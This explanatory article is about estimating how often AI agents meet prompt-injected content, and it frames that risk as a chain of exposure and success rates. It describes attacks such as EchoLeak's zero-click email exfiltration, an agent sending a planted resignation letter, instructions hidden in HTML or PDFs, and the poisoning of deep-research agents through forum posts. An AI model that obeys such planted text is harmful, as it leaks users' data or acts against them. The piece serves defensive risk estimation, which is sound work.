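# Estimating how often AI agents encounter attacker-controlled content

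## Why a risk claim about prompt injection needs an exposure rate

An AI agent is a language model that reads outside content and takes actions with tools, such as browsing the web, sending email or running code. In the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, for example, the model views the pages its user would see, and clicks and types in the same browser. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), such an agent may read emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forum threads, social media posts and any page on the web during ordinary work. Other people write most of that text, and a few of them include instructions meant for the agent.

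Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content an agent reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's. It is called indirect because the attacker needs no access to the AI system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model does so. Agents with more powers can do more damage. In a demonstration by OpenAI, an automated attacker put an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email while working on the request and sent the resignation letter.

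### Why models do not keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the visitor's text in a form that the database can never treat as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model uses all of it to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word).

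Early measurements fit that account. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine leading models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Neither prompt engineering nor fine-tuning produced a model that separated them reliably and remained useful. Developers have also trained models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything a tool returns. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) covers attacks that exploit this ranking by making low-ranked text pass for high-ranked text.

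*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on why prompt injection works. The researchers asked agents to summarise a web page that contained a hidden order to upload a file of secrets. The plain order succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, where it reached 26%. Adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70%. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect whom the model treats as the source of a passage. In a case study on one model, text that sounded like the model's reasoning registered as its reasoning even when it was labelled as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to steal data through an agent, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where they measured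 the most.

The training does help, but it only gives an agent some probability of resisting an attack, and that probability depends on how the attack is worded. Any safety claim therefore has to include that probability.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailboxes, files and chats. An attacker only had to send an employee one email worded like ordinary business correspondence. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, instructions in the email led it to leak confidential data from its context to the attacker. The attack was labeled "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open or click anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling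 Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the email could come from any address.

Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public learned of it on 11 June 2025. Microsoft said it had no evidence of anyone using the attack in the wild (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Even so, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). These scores measure how bad a flaw is if someone exploits it, not how often that happens.

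### Residual risk and safety cases

Prompt injection will leave some residual risk, meaning risk that remains after defences are accounted for. David C tells security teams to expect risk that no product removes, to manage it through design and monitoring, and to keep language models out of systems that cannot tolerate it. Companies that sell agents largely agree. OpenAI thinks the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes it as something a company has to keep working on. Since some risk will remain, it is useful to estimate how large it is, and the estimate needs a unit of time, such as successful attacks per year.

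A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Operators of hazardous sites, such as nuclear and offshore installations, have long written safety cases for their regulators. The argument starts from a top claim, for instance that an email assistant at a certain law firm will leak client papers through prompt injection less than once in fifty years, and splits it into smaller claims until each rests on something measured or inspected. To show that the risk is acceptable, the argument must estimate its size and compare it with a tolerable limit. The evidence must also apply to the specific deployment, with its own inbox and reading habits.

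### What a success rate leaves out

Developers usually publish an attack success rate, the share of encounters or test attempts in which the agent follows the planted instruction. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against its browser extension running Claude Opus 4.5, with an attacker given 100 attempts in each test environment. The company added that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk.

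A benchmark can measure how often an agent obeys hostile instructions, but the risk also depends on how often the agent meets them. Suppose an agent obeys 1% of the hostile instructions it meets. If it meets one a year, its owner should expect one successful attack per century, but if it meets a hundred a day, the owner should expect one every day. The expected harm differs by a factor of 36,500, even though the model, defences and benchmark score are the same.

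Tests cannot measure the exposure rate, because the testers decide how many attacks the agent will face. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition in attacking agents and divided the number of successful attacks by the number of chats in which someone attacked. That is a sensible measure of robustness, but it covers only chats with an attack, whereas an agent at work spends most of its time on pages where nobody has planted one.

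A risk claim needs an exposure rate even when an agent scores well on attack benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were independent samples of what the agent will meet, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. At that upper limit, an agent that encounters one attack a year would be compromised about once every 43 years, while an agent that encounters a hundred a day would be compromised more than 800 times a year. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures from another benchmark, in which the same model was the most robust of those compared, but the chance of a successful attack still rose from 0.2%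 for a single attempt to 2.0% within fifteen.

### The chain from reading to loss

Five quantities connect what an agent reads to what its owner loses.

| Symbol | Quantity | For an assistant that handles email |
|---|---|---|
| N | Items the agent reads in a period | Messages its tools open in a year |
| π | Share of those items that carry a hostile instruction | Share of messages with text written to hijack an assistant |
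| r | Share of those instructions that reach the model | Share that get past filters and into the model's input |
| s | Share of the instructions reaching the model that the agent obeys | Share that it acts on |
| L | Loss per success | Cost of one leaked thread or one false payment |

The expected loss over the period is N × π × r × s × L. The product N × π × r is the encounter rate, the number of hostile instructions that reach the agent's model per task, day or year. An attack success rate estimates s, or r and s combined when the test includes filters, and a severity score is a rough guide to L.

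It is easy to overlook r by assuming that an agent reads everything on a page it opens. In EchoLeak, the hostile email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it from the mailbox. For web pages, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70% of the planted instructions collected were in parts of a page's code that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments and metadata. An agent that reads only the visible text would miss most of these, unlike one that reads the raw code.

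Some experiments measure r and s separately. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) planted instructions in the records of simulated apps and logged whether the text reached the agent. It did in 53.4% of runs, and agents followed it in 20.4% of those, or about 11% of all runs. The 53.4% is a poor guide to real inboxes, because most scenarios included an added sentence telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails. Reporting only the 11% would hide how often the attack failed because the text never reached the agent and how often it failed because the agent didn't follow it. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), a test of the agent software DeepSeek Harness, found that the attack succeeded fully in 5.6% of 14,560 runs by one of its two scoring methods. In a further 21.6%, the hostile text reached the model, and the agent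 neither carried out any part of the attack nor explicitly refused it.

### Four things that get counted as exposure

An agent comparing hotels for its user opens a page of guest reviews. Anyone can post there, so the page is attacker-writable content, meaning that an outsider could write or alter its text, whether or not anyone has. If a guest posts a line asking any AI that reads it to answer like a pirate, the page contains a planted instruction, which is text that its author addressed to an AI system and placed in content, whether for hostile, playful or protective reasons. If a fraudster adds a review telling agents to send him the user's booking details, the page contains a hostile instruction, which is one that would harm the agent's user or operator if obeyed. But if the agent loads only the first twenty reviews and the fraudster's is the thirty-fifth, the agent has not encountered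 the hostile instruction.

The number of pages attackers can write to is a poor estimate of the number that contain planted instructions. Attacker-writable pages are very common, but Khodayari and colleagues confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight in a million. If "writable" means open to visitors' comments, some pages with planted instructions aren't writable, because site operators themselves placed 80.6% of those instructions.

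Deciding whether a planted instruction is hostile takes judgement. In work published in April 2026, Google searched an archive of the public web for known injection phrases. Most of the raw matches were articles and research papers that merely quoted such phrases. The real injections included pranks, notes to help an AI summarise a page properly, attempts to get a business recommended over its rivals, and requests that AI systems stay away. Only a small number were meant to steal data, and several others to delete files. One site owner, apparently in self-defence, directed AI readers to a page that sends text without end. An agent that obeyed would waste its operator's money, so the instruction is hostile by the definition above, with a small L, whatever the owner intended. Because some planted instructions are not hostile, prevalence, the share of items in a stated collection that carry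 a planted instruction, is an upper limit on π for that collection, provided that the search missed nothing.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack is meant for any agent that happens to read it. The Google researchers describe attackers who seed websites in the hope that some AI system will browse them. Because these attackers don't know which agents will come, an agent's encounters rise with the amount it reads, and a sample of similar pages can show how common the hostile text is. A background rate can therefore be measured, though it is uneven across sites. The 9,676 pages sit on only 285 hosts, so an agent that regularly visits one of those hosts will encounter far more hostile text than average.

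A targeted attack aims at a chosen victim. EchoLeak suits such attacks because an attacker can pick a company, find an employee's address and send the message. Whether that message arrives depends on how much he values the company's data and how hard the attack is. Halving the number of emails the assistant handles would not halve his interest in the company, and a survey of web pages or other people's inboxes would not reveal that interest. He also has reason to raise r by writing an email that the assistant is likely to retrieve.

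An attacker can also raise s, the rate at which injections succeed. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, first tested a fixed set of injections against seven agents on 1,024 tasks, and these succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. It then revised the attacks based on each agent's responses, with up to 64 attempts per task, and success rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate against the fixed attacks, at 0.49%, but the revised attacks succeeded on 65.23% of its tasks. The fixed rates are closer to what an untargeted attack achieves, but they may be too low even for that, because an attacker can test injections privately against a popular agent before posting them.

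This persistence is the basis for the objection that rates mean nothing against an adversary, and for a remark on Simon Willison's Weblog that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless". The remark is close to right when an attacker has already chosen a victim and can keep trying. A firm with reason to expect such an attacker should estimate that risk separately, replacing N × π with the probability that the attacker tries at all, and the success rate of fixed attacks with that of revised attacks.

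## Listing and counting what an agent reads

An operator can use its own logs to estimate N, the number of items its agent reads, and r, the share of hostile instructions that reach the model. It should do this before relying on an outside figure for how common hostile text is, because a figure per web page is little help for an agent that mostly reads email.

### The channels

The first job is to list every route by which text gets into the model and to note who could have written it.

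| Channel | What enters the model | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Titles and extracts, including those of pages the agent never opens | Owners of the listed sites, and visitors whose posts appear in the extracts |
| Opened pages | Page text or images, depending on the tool | The site's operator, its advertisers, its visitors |
| Email and invitations | Subject, body, quoted replies | Anyone who has the address |
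| Attachments and shared documents | Text extracted from the file | The sender, and anyone who edited the file earlier |
| Tool output | Results of commands, database queries and calls to other services | Depends on where the tool got the text |
| Skill and project files | Written procedures that the agent loads before it starts work | The file's publisher and contributors |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Whoever wrote the text behind the notes |

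A lot of the web text that agents read is recorded as tool output. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) analysed logs of 153 coding-agent sessions from a training workshop for data curators, with 5,816 tool calls, or about 38 a session. The web-fetching tool accounted for only 4% of the calls. Shell commands accounted for 47%, and some of those ran curl, a program that downloads content from a web address. Counting only calls to the web-fetching tool would have missed the text that curl downloaded.

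People tend to trust skill files because they have reviewed them. But *When Skills Lie* (2026) points out that the model receives the raw file, including comments that don't appear in the formatted version a reviewer reads. Memory can multiply encounters, because an agent that saves a planted instruction as a note reads it again in every later session that loads the note. The log should therefore give the note's original source as its author.

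The operator then draws a sample of real tasks and writes one line for each item a tool returned. Each line gives the task, the channel, the host or sender, the length, and the widest group of people who could have written the text.

### The unit

Suppose a log lists everything an office assistant reads while completing ten tasks in a day. An item counts as exposed if it is a web page with visitors' posts or a message from outside the firm.

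| Task | Items read | Exposed items | Tokens read | Tokens from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a colleague's report | 1 document | 0 | 12,000 | 0 |
| Look up a price on a maker's site | 2 pages | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Find a free slot in the calendar | 1 calendar | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Reformat a spreadsheet | 1 file | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Find a rule in the staff handbook | 1 document | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
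| Check a museum's opening hours | 1 page | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Answer a customer's email | 1 message | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Compare hotels | 12 pages | 4 | 36,000 | 13,000 |
| Research a market | 60 pages | 3 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| Sort the morning's mail | 20 messages | 12 | 15,000 | 8,000 |

The 75 web pages came from 40 hosts. The seven exposed pages came from just two of them, a booking site and a forum.

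| Unit | Exposed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web host | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Token | 32,000 | 400,000 | 8% |
| Web page | 7 | 75 | 9% |
| Item of any kind | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Task | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Email message | 13 | 21 | 62% |
| Agent-year | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Every row describes the same day. N should be in the same unit as the prevalence figure. A web crawl measures the rate of planted instructions per page or per host, while a mail provider's figure will be per message, so an agent that reads both web pages and email needs a separate N for each.

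Whether to count pages or hosts depends on who plants the text. In the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues, instructions from site operators appeared on 7,491 pages across 179 hosts, about 42 pages per host, because a single server setting can add the same line to every page. Forty pages from one such site are therefore closer to one independent sample than to forty. Instructions in visitors' comments appeared on 127 pages across 81 hosts. For job adverts and similar listings, pages are the better unit, since 25 hosts carried 2,058 affected pages and many of those had separate authors.

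Counting tokens helps estimate cost, but it is a poor measure of exposure, because a planted instruction can be a single sentence and a page ten times as long does not contain ten times as many. Counting tasks matches the way many testers report attack success, but it treats a task that reads one customer email the same as a task that reads a mailbox with twelve outside messages. A safety case usually needs a figure per agent-year. The share of agent-years with any exposure is useless, because almost every agent reads something an outsider wrote. A count of items is more informative, since 250 days like this one come to 25,000 items, of which 5,000 are exposed.

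The log should record who could have written each item instead of only marking it attacker-controlled or not, because that label depends on whom the operator distrusts. An operator who also distrusts site owners would count all 75 pages and the 13 outside messages, or 88 of the 100 items.

### What a page contains and what the model receives

Browser agents read a page as text, as images of the rendered page, or as both (*What It Is, Not What It Says*, 2026). The text may come from the DOM, the browser's internal model of the page, or from the accessibility tree, a simplified version that browsers build for screen readers. In *Harness Matters* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues surveyed 68 popular GitHub projects for web agents and found that 67.7% encoded pages as text and 39.8% could use screenshots or rendered layouts, with some supporting both.

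Each form passes on different hidden text.

| Where the instruction is | Plain text stripped from the source | Raw HTML | Raw response with headers | Accessibility snapshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP header | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| HTML comment, metadata or structured data | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Image description (alt text) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Block that the page's styling switches off (display:none) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
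| White text on a white background | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visible text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

HTTP headers are lines that a server sends ahead of the page. The table gives typical behaviour, but tools with the same description can differ. For example, software that takes text from a live browser usually drops the switched-off blocks, while software that strips tags from the source keeps them. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) therefore gave its models both the full source of each test page and the text a browser displays.

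The number of planted instructions that reach a model depends on the form in which it reads the page. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections, published on 15 September 2026, with six instructions for AI readers. Saxton put them in an HTML comment, a display:none block, white text, an image's alt text, a one-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers, and a visible note. His text extractor dropped the comment and the alt text and passed the other four to the model as ordinary page text, so r was four in six. Raw HTML would have delivered all six, an accessibility snapshot probably three, and a screenshot one. He asked the agent about the bins by three routes, and each time it answered the question, listed the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them, so s was zero in three runs. The test covered only one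 page on one home-built system, and three runs are too few to put a useful limit on s.

The same calculation is possible for the 15,387 planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed on the real web. Of these, 7,887 were in HTTP headers, mostly in a made-up field called X-AI. Another 2,892 were in comments, structured data and metadata, and 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. A tool that returns headers could pass on nearly all of these. Raw HTML would pass on about 47%, and stripped text at most about 30%. When the researchers loaded the pages again in January 2026, only 236 of the 2,939 element-based instructions they could still find were visible. If that 8% holds for the rest, a screenshot would show roughly 2% of the total. For web pages, r can therefore differ by a factor of about forty between agents that visit the same sites.

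These shares have some weaknesses. Two of the three sources behind the 15,387 were search engines for internet-connected servers, which may overrepresent headers; in the web crawl alone, headers carried about 45%. The researchers also classed text as hidden when its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Some of that text is only faint, and a model might still be able to read it in a screenshot. Attackers who want to reach agents will put instructions where they survive extraction, so r is probably higher for hostile instructions than for the whole collection.

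An agent that combines several forms of the same content receives everything that any of them passes on, but it also has more to read. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, ran a browser agent on five tasks and found that giving it the accessibility tree, the HTML and a screenshot together used 4.8 times as many input tokens per step as the accessibility tree alone. In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, raw responses caused errors in 25.8% of runs because they exceeded some models' input limits, against 0.7% for plain text. But plain text removes the cues that mark an instruction as hidden, and models then obey the instruction more often.

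The text an attachment displays can also differ from the text it contains. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes text that matches its background, sits under an image or has zero opacity, all of which remains when software exports a PDF to text. Attackers can also alter a file's fonts so that the letters on the page differ from the characters an extractor reads, as *CrackedPDFs* (2026) discusses. Checking the document by eye therefore doesn't show a person the same text that the model gets.

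To measure r directly, an operator can put a different harmless phrase in each position on a page it controls, run the agent's normal tools on the page, and search the exact model input for the phrases. Weighting the results by how often attackers use each position gives an overall r. For a mailbox, the operator can send marked messages and count how many the assistant opens in a month of ordinary use.

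### Published counts of items per task

Few published studies count the pages an agent reads, and their counts differ. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark of long web searches, 16 models each made 100 runs. Depending on the model, they opened an average of 7.7 to 18.4 distinct addresses per run, on 4.7 to 9.2 domains. Deployed agents appear to read much less. Chang and colleagues analysed one day of traffic from an office agent and counted 4,389 page fetches in 2,386 sessions, or 1.8 per session. The average over all the agent's sessions would be lower, because the count left out sessions with no fetch. An operator who took N from the benchmark would have overestimated this agent's page reading at least fourfold.

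In the same traffic, about 24% of addresses were fetched more than once, and they accounted for 64% of fetches. Each fetch could expose the agent to a hostile instruction, so N should include repeats. But a sample of 1,000 fetches covers far fewer than 1,000 pages, and a single poisoned page that many users need would produce a burst of encounters.

Search counts are easier to find. A question-answering agent in the same study made 373,678 searches in 141,376 sessions, about 2.6 per session. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) grouped 14.44 million requests made to a research search service between June and December 2025 into 3.97 million sessions. Of these sessions, 48% had a single query, and 90% of the rest had ten or fewer. Earlier studies of people searching the web found an average of 1.7 queries per session, and 78% of sessions had only one.

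Counting only queries understates how much text enters the model, because each query returns several documents. In the multi-query sessions that Ning and colleagues labelled, agents looking for a fact averaged 4.0 queries per session and requested 7.7 documents per query, or about 31 documents in total. Agents looking for how-to instructions averaged 3.8 queries but requested 37.3 documents per query, or about 140 in total. The number of distinct documents is lower, because agents often repeat a query with small changes and get mostly the same results.

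The long tail is clearest in coding work. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026.

| Tool calls | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 25 | 101 | 176 | 1,438 |
| Per user request | 2 | 11 | 30 | 113 |

Most of these calls ran commands or handled files, so their number is an upper limit on outside reading and probably well above the actual amount. The distribution still matters for N, because an annual total is the number of tasks multiplied by the mean. Using the median session instead would give a quarter of the true figure. The busiest 1% of sessions made at least 14% of all the calls. The gap between the two rows also shows why an operator has to define a task, since a session can contain one request or more than a hundred.

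Benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate how much an agent reads in ordinary use. Search benchmarks tend to overestimate it because they use hard questions that need many pages. Coding benchmarks tend to underestimate it because, as Zhu and colleagues note, they test one isolated request of the many that go into building a real project. Some benchmarks also allow only certain tools, which changes the mix of channels the agent reads from.

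### Sampling real sessions

A simple random sample can easily miss the busiest sessions. A sample of 100 sessions has a 37% chance of containing none from the busiest 1%, and the estimate of N will then be too low. A program can count tool calls quickly, so an operator can count them for every session and identify authors, which is slower, only for a sample. That sample could include every session above the 90th percentile for tool calls and one in twenty of the rest, with each session from the rest counted twenty times in the total.

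The sample should also cover each type of task. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A sample drawn in proportion to calls could contain very little email or browsing, where most of the text written by outsiders may be.

Privacy limits what anyone outside the operator can learn. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of messages and tool results before releasing their data, leaving character counts and timings. Ning and colleagues' logs have no prompts and no record of which results the agent relied on, and the search service ran on stored copies of the web. Such data can help estimate N but cannot show who wrote the text. Developers hold the full records and publish summaries. For example, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent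 autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions, analysed with a tool designed to protect users' privacy, and Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in a similar way.

An operator can apply the same idea on a small scale. A program inside its own systems labels each item by channel and possible author, then stores only the labels, the host and the length. It does not store full web addresses because they can contain names or account numbers. It has to label each item before discarding the rest because the host alone does not show whether the page carried visitors' posts.

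The count also goes out of date when the agent changes. In *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), a larger model made up to 265% more search calls than a smaller one, and the longest run had 186 steps.

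## How much of the web outsiders can write to

An operator that has not yet labelled its own log by author may look for a published estimate of how much of the web an attacker could write to. These estimates range from less than 1% to about 30%, and 100% is also defensible. They differ partly because people use "attacker-writable" in three senses.

### Three senses of "attacker-writable"

In the widest sense, outsiders can write to the whole open web, because anyone can register a site and publish on it. Attackers do this in bulk. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) cites the Doppelganger influence operation, which built more than 700 sites that imitated real news outlets. Because the widest sense covers every page, it doesn't help an operator tell one page from another. The quantity to estimate here is how often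 a search or a link takes the agent to a site that an attacker owns.

A narrower sense covers text that a third party adds to a page someone else runs. Much of it is user-generated content, such as visitors' comments, reviews and forum posts. Other companies' scripts insert the rest, such as advertisements, video players and chat boxes.

The last sense covers first-party content, the text a site's operator publishes, which an outsider can change only by breaking in, for example with an editor's stolen password. Almost any site could be broken into, so the share of pages attackers could alter this way is again close to 100%. An estimate requires the share they have altered at a given moment, which is presumably far smaller.

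Outsiders can sometimes pay to place text on sites they can't edit, as when a campaign buys space on a newspaper's site. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) examined the sources that AI search services cite when they answer questions about elections. Earned and paid press coverage together made up 46.4% to 60.9% of the citations.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, give a rough estimate of how much text on the web is user-generated. They sorted pages totalling 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 24 formats. A large model labelled a sample, and a small classifier trained on those labels classified the rest. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the text and personal blogs 22.9%. Together they make up 31%, but they carry different risks, because anyone can post in a forum, while a blog's main text comes from its owner, who is a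 stranger to the agent's operator.

The 8.3% figure probably understates the share of text that visitors can add. It excludes question-and-answer forums and user reviews, which have their own categories. The classifier also gives each page a single format, so a news article with two hundred comments counts as a news article. Before sorting the pages, the researchers filtered and deduplicated the archive from 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion, which must have removed a good deal of spam. More importantly, the figure describes text collected to train models, while an agent reads what a search engine returns, which can be a very different mix.

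### User-generated pages in deep research

Deep-research agents take a question, run many web searches and write a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, logged every page that three open-source agents (Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink) retrieved for 176 questions. All three used the same Google search interface and the model GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also put the questions to OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, commercial products that show only the pages they cite.

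The 176 questions fall into 11 clusters of similar requests worded differently, such as how to cancel a Comcast internet contract or where to have brunch in Detroit. The researchers counted a page as user-generated if it was on Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium or Quora.

| Agent | Pages retrieved | User-generated pages | Share of retrieved pages | User-generated pages per question | User-generated share of citations |
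|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 2,200 | 368 | 16.7% | 2.1 | 16.9% |
| STORM | 5,007 | 935 | 18.7% | 5.3 | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 1,043 | 244 | 23.4% | 1.4 | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | 0.4% |

OmniThink had the highest share of user-generated pages, but STORM retrieved almost four times as many per question because it retrieved far more pages overall. Operators comparing agents should therefore look at both the count and the share. More than half of each open agent's user-generated pages came from Reddit.

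The choice of topics raises these shares, because the researchers picked subjects on which people value other users' advice and manipulation could be profitable. They do not present the questions as typical of web use. Counting only eight sites lowers the shares. The example reports cite Comcast's customer forum, a Yelp page and user comments on Drugs.com, none of which is on the list. The list also treats a Medium post, which only its author can edit, like a Reddit thread that anyone can join. An office agent that mostly looks up suppliers and regulations would probably retrieve a smaller share from these platforms, but its operator should check that against a sample of the agent's log.

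Agents also kept retrieving the same pages for different questions. The researchers called a page recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions in a cluster, and found 54 recurring user-generated pages for Co-STORM, 163 for STORM and 40 for OmniThink. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for all 11 questions in its cluster. The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. In STORM, questions about cancelling Comcast produced 48, while those about weight-loss supplements produced one. Of the 181 recurring pages that Co-STORM or STORM found, 37 recurred in both.

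An attacker can run the same searches as an agent, see which pages keep appearing, and target one of them. Hostile text may therefore be more common on the pages agents read most than its average prevalence across the web suggests.

It is hard to estimate exposure from the citation figures for commercial products. Only three of the 748 citations from OpenAI Deep Research (0.4%) were to user-generated pages. The product may rarely read such pages, or it may read them and cite other sources. Text can influence an agent that never cites it, so 0.4% is not an upper limit on the share of user-generated text the product reads.

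### The poisoning test

Zhang and colleagues then tested what happens when one of the recurring pages carries false text. They used software to intercept the agent's search results, without changing the live web. Whenever a chosen page appeared, the software added a short recommendation for an invented product, restaurant or service to the text the agent received. In the main test, the chosen page for each agent and topic was the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in normal runs.

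In one version, the agent got only the search extract, about 25 words per page. In another, it got whole Reddit threads, and the software altered three pages per topic instead of one.

| Result | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract: altered text reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Extract: report named the invented item, when the text reached the agent | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
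| Extract: report named the invented item, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Whole thread: altered text reached the agent | 35.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Whole thread: report named the invented item, when the text reached the agent | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Whole thread: report named the invented item, all runs | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

The invented item appeared in 22–37% of reports over all runs with extracts. The paper's abstract gives a higher rate, 38–51%, because it counts only the runs in which the altered text reached the agent.

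The rows on whether the text reached the agent matter most for an exposure estimate. They give the chance that an agent working on a question encounters a planted text, if someone has planted it on a page the agent tends to find. That chance should be similar for an instruction to leak data, because a search engine mostly returns a thread for its topic, not for one added line. The rates at which reports named the item apply less well to such an instruction. The added text was a false recommendation, which an agent can repeat without noticing anything odd, while a model has more reason to refuse an order to send someone's files elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model.

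Several features of the simulation probably overstate exposure. It added the false text to every search extract of the chosen page, whereas a real search engine chooses which lines of a thread to show. A real post would also have to survive the forum's moderators and wait for the search engine to index it, and Zhang and colleagues measured neither. But they put the false text at the end of the content, where some agents are likely to cut it off, which could understate exposure.

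Exposure also fell when the questions were more varied. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already attempting such manipulation. The researchers then ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from posts in such forums. The altered text reached the agent in 99 runs (21.5%), and the invented compound appeared in 46 reports (10%).

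An operator can block these platforms. When the researchers blocked all eight for Co-STORM, the agent retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and a scoring model rated its reports 4.26 out of 5 instead of 4.30. The researchers doubt that the score would reflect the loss of first-hand experience, which is often why people read forums. Blocking looks worthwhile for an agent that does not need such advice, though the block would not cover customer forums and review sites outside the list.

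### Reviews and posts

Anyone with an account can post on most review sites and forums, though some shops accept reviews only from people who bought the item. Filters and moderators screen posts, but their quality varies. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese Wikipedia editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade. They also cite research finding that Reddit communities with well-established rules did much more of their own moderation, while others regularly upvoted material from unreliable sources.

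A platform that publishes a fake-review rate can normally count only the fakes it caught, usually as a share of submitted reviews, but an agent reads the reviews that remain. Suppose a site receives 1,000 reviews, rejects 80 fakes, and reports a rate of 8%. If its filter catches 80% of fakes, there were 100, and 20 of the 920 displayed reviews are fake, or about 2%. If the filter catches only half, there were 160, and 80 of the 920 are fake, or nearly 9%. Measuring the share that remains requires checking a sample of displayed reviews by some method other than the filter.

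A fake-review rate can show how easily a determined stranger gets text past a site's checks, but even an accurate rate would not measure how common hostile instructions are. A fake review misleads shoppers and need not contain anything addressed to an AI system, and a real customer could add a line meant for agents to an honest review.

### Advertisements

To place an ad through Google, a person needs an advertiser account and text that passes Google's review. Google verifies advertisers' identities and uses software to screen the ads. PPC Land, an advertising news site, reports that by the end of 2025 Google was instantly reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads, which Google assembles from lines the advertiser supplies.

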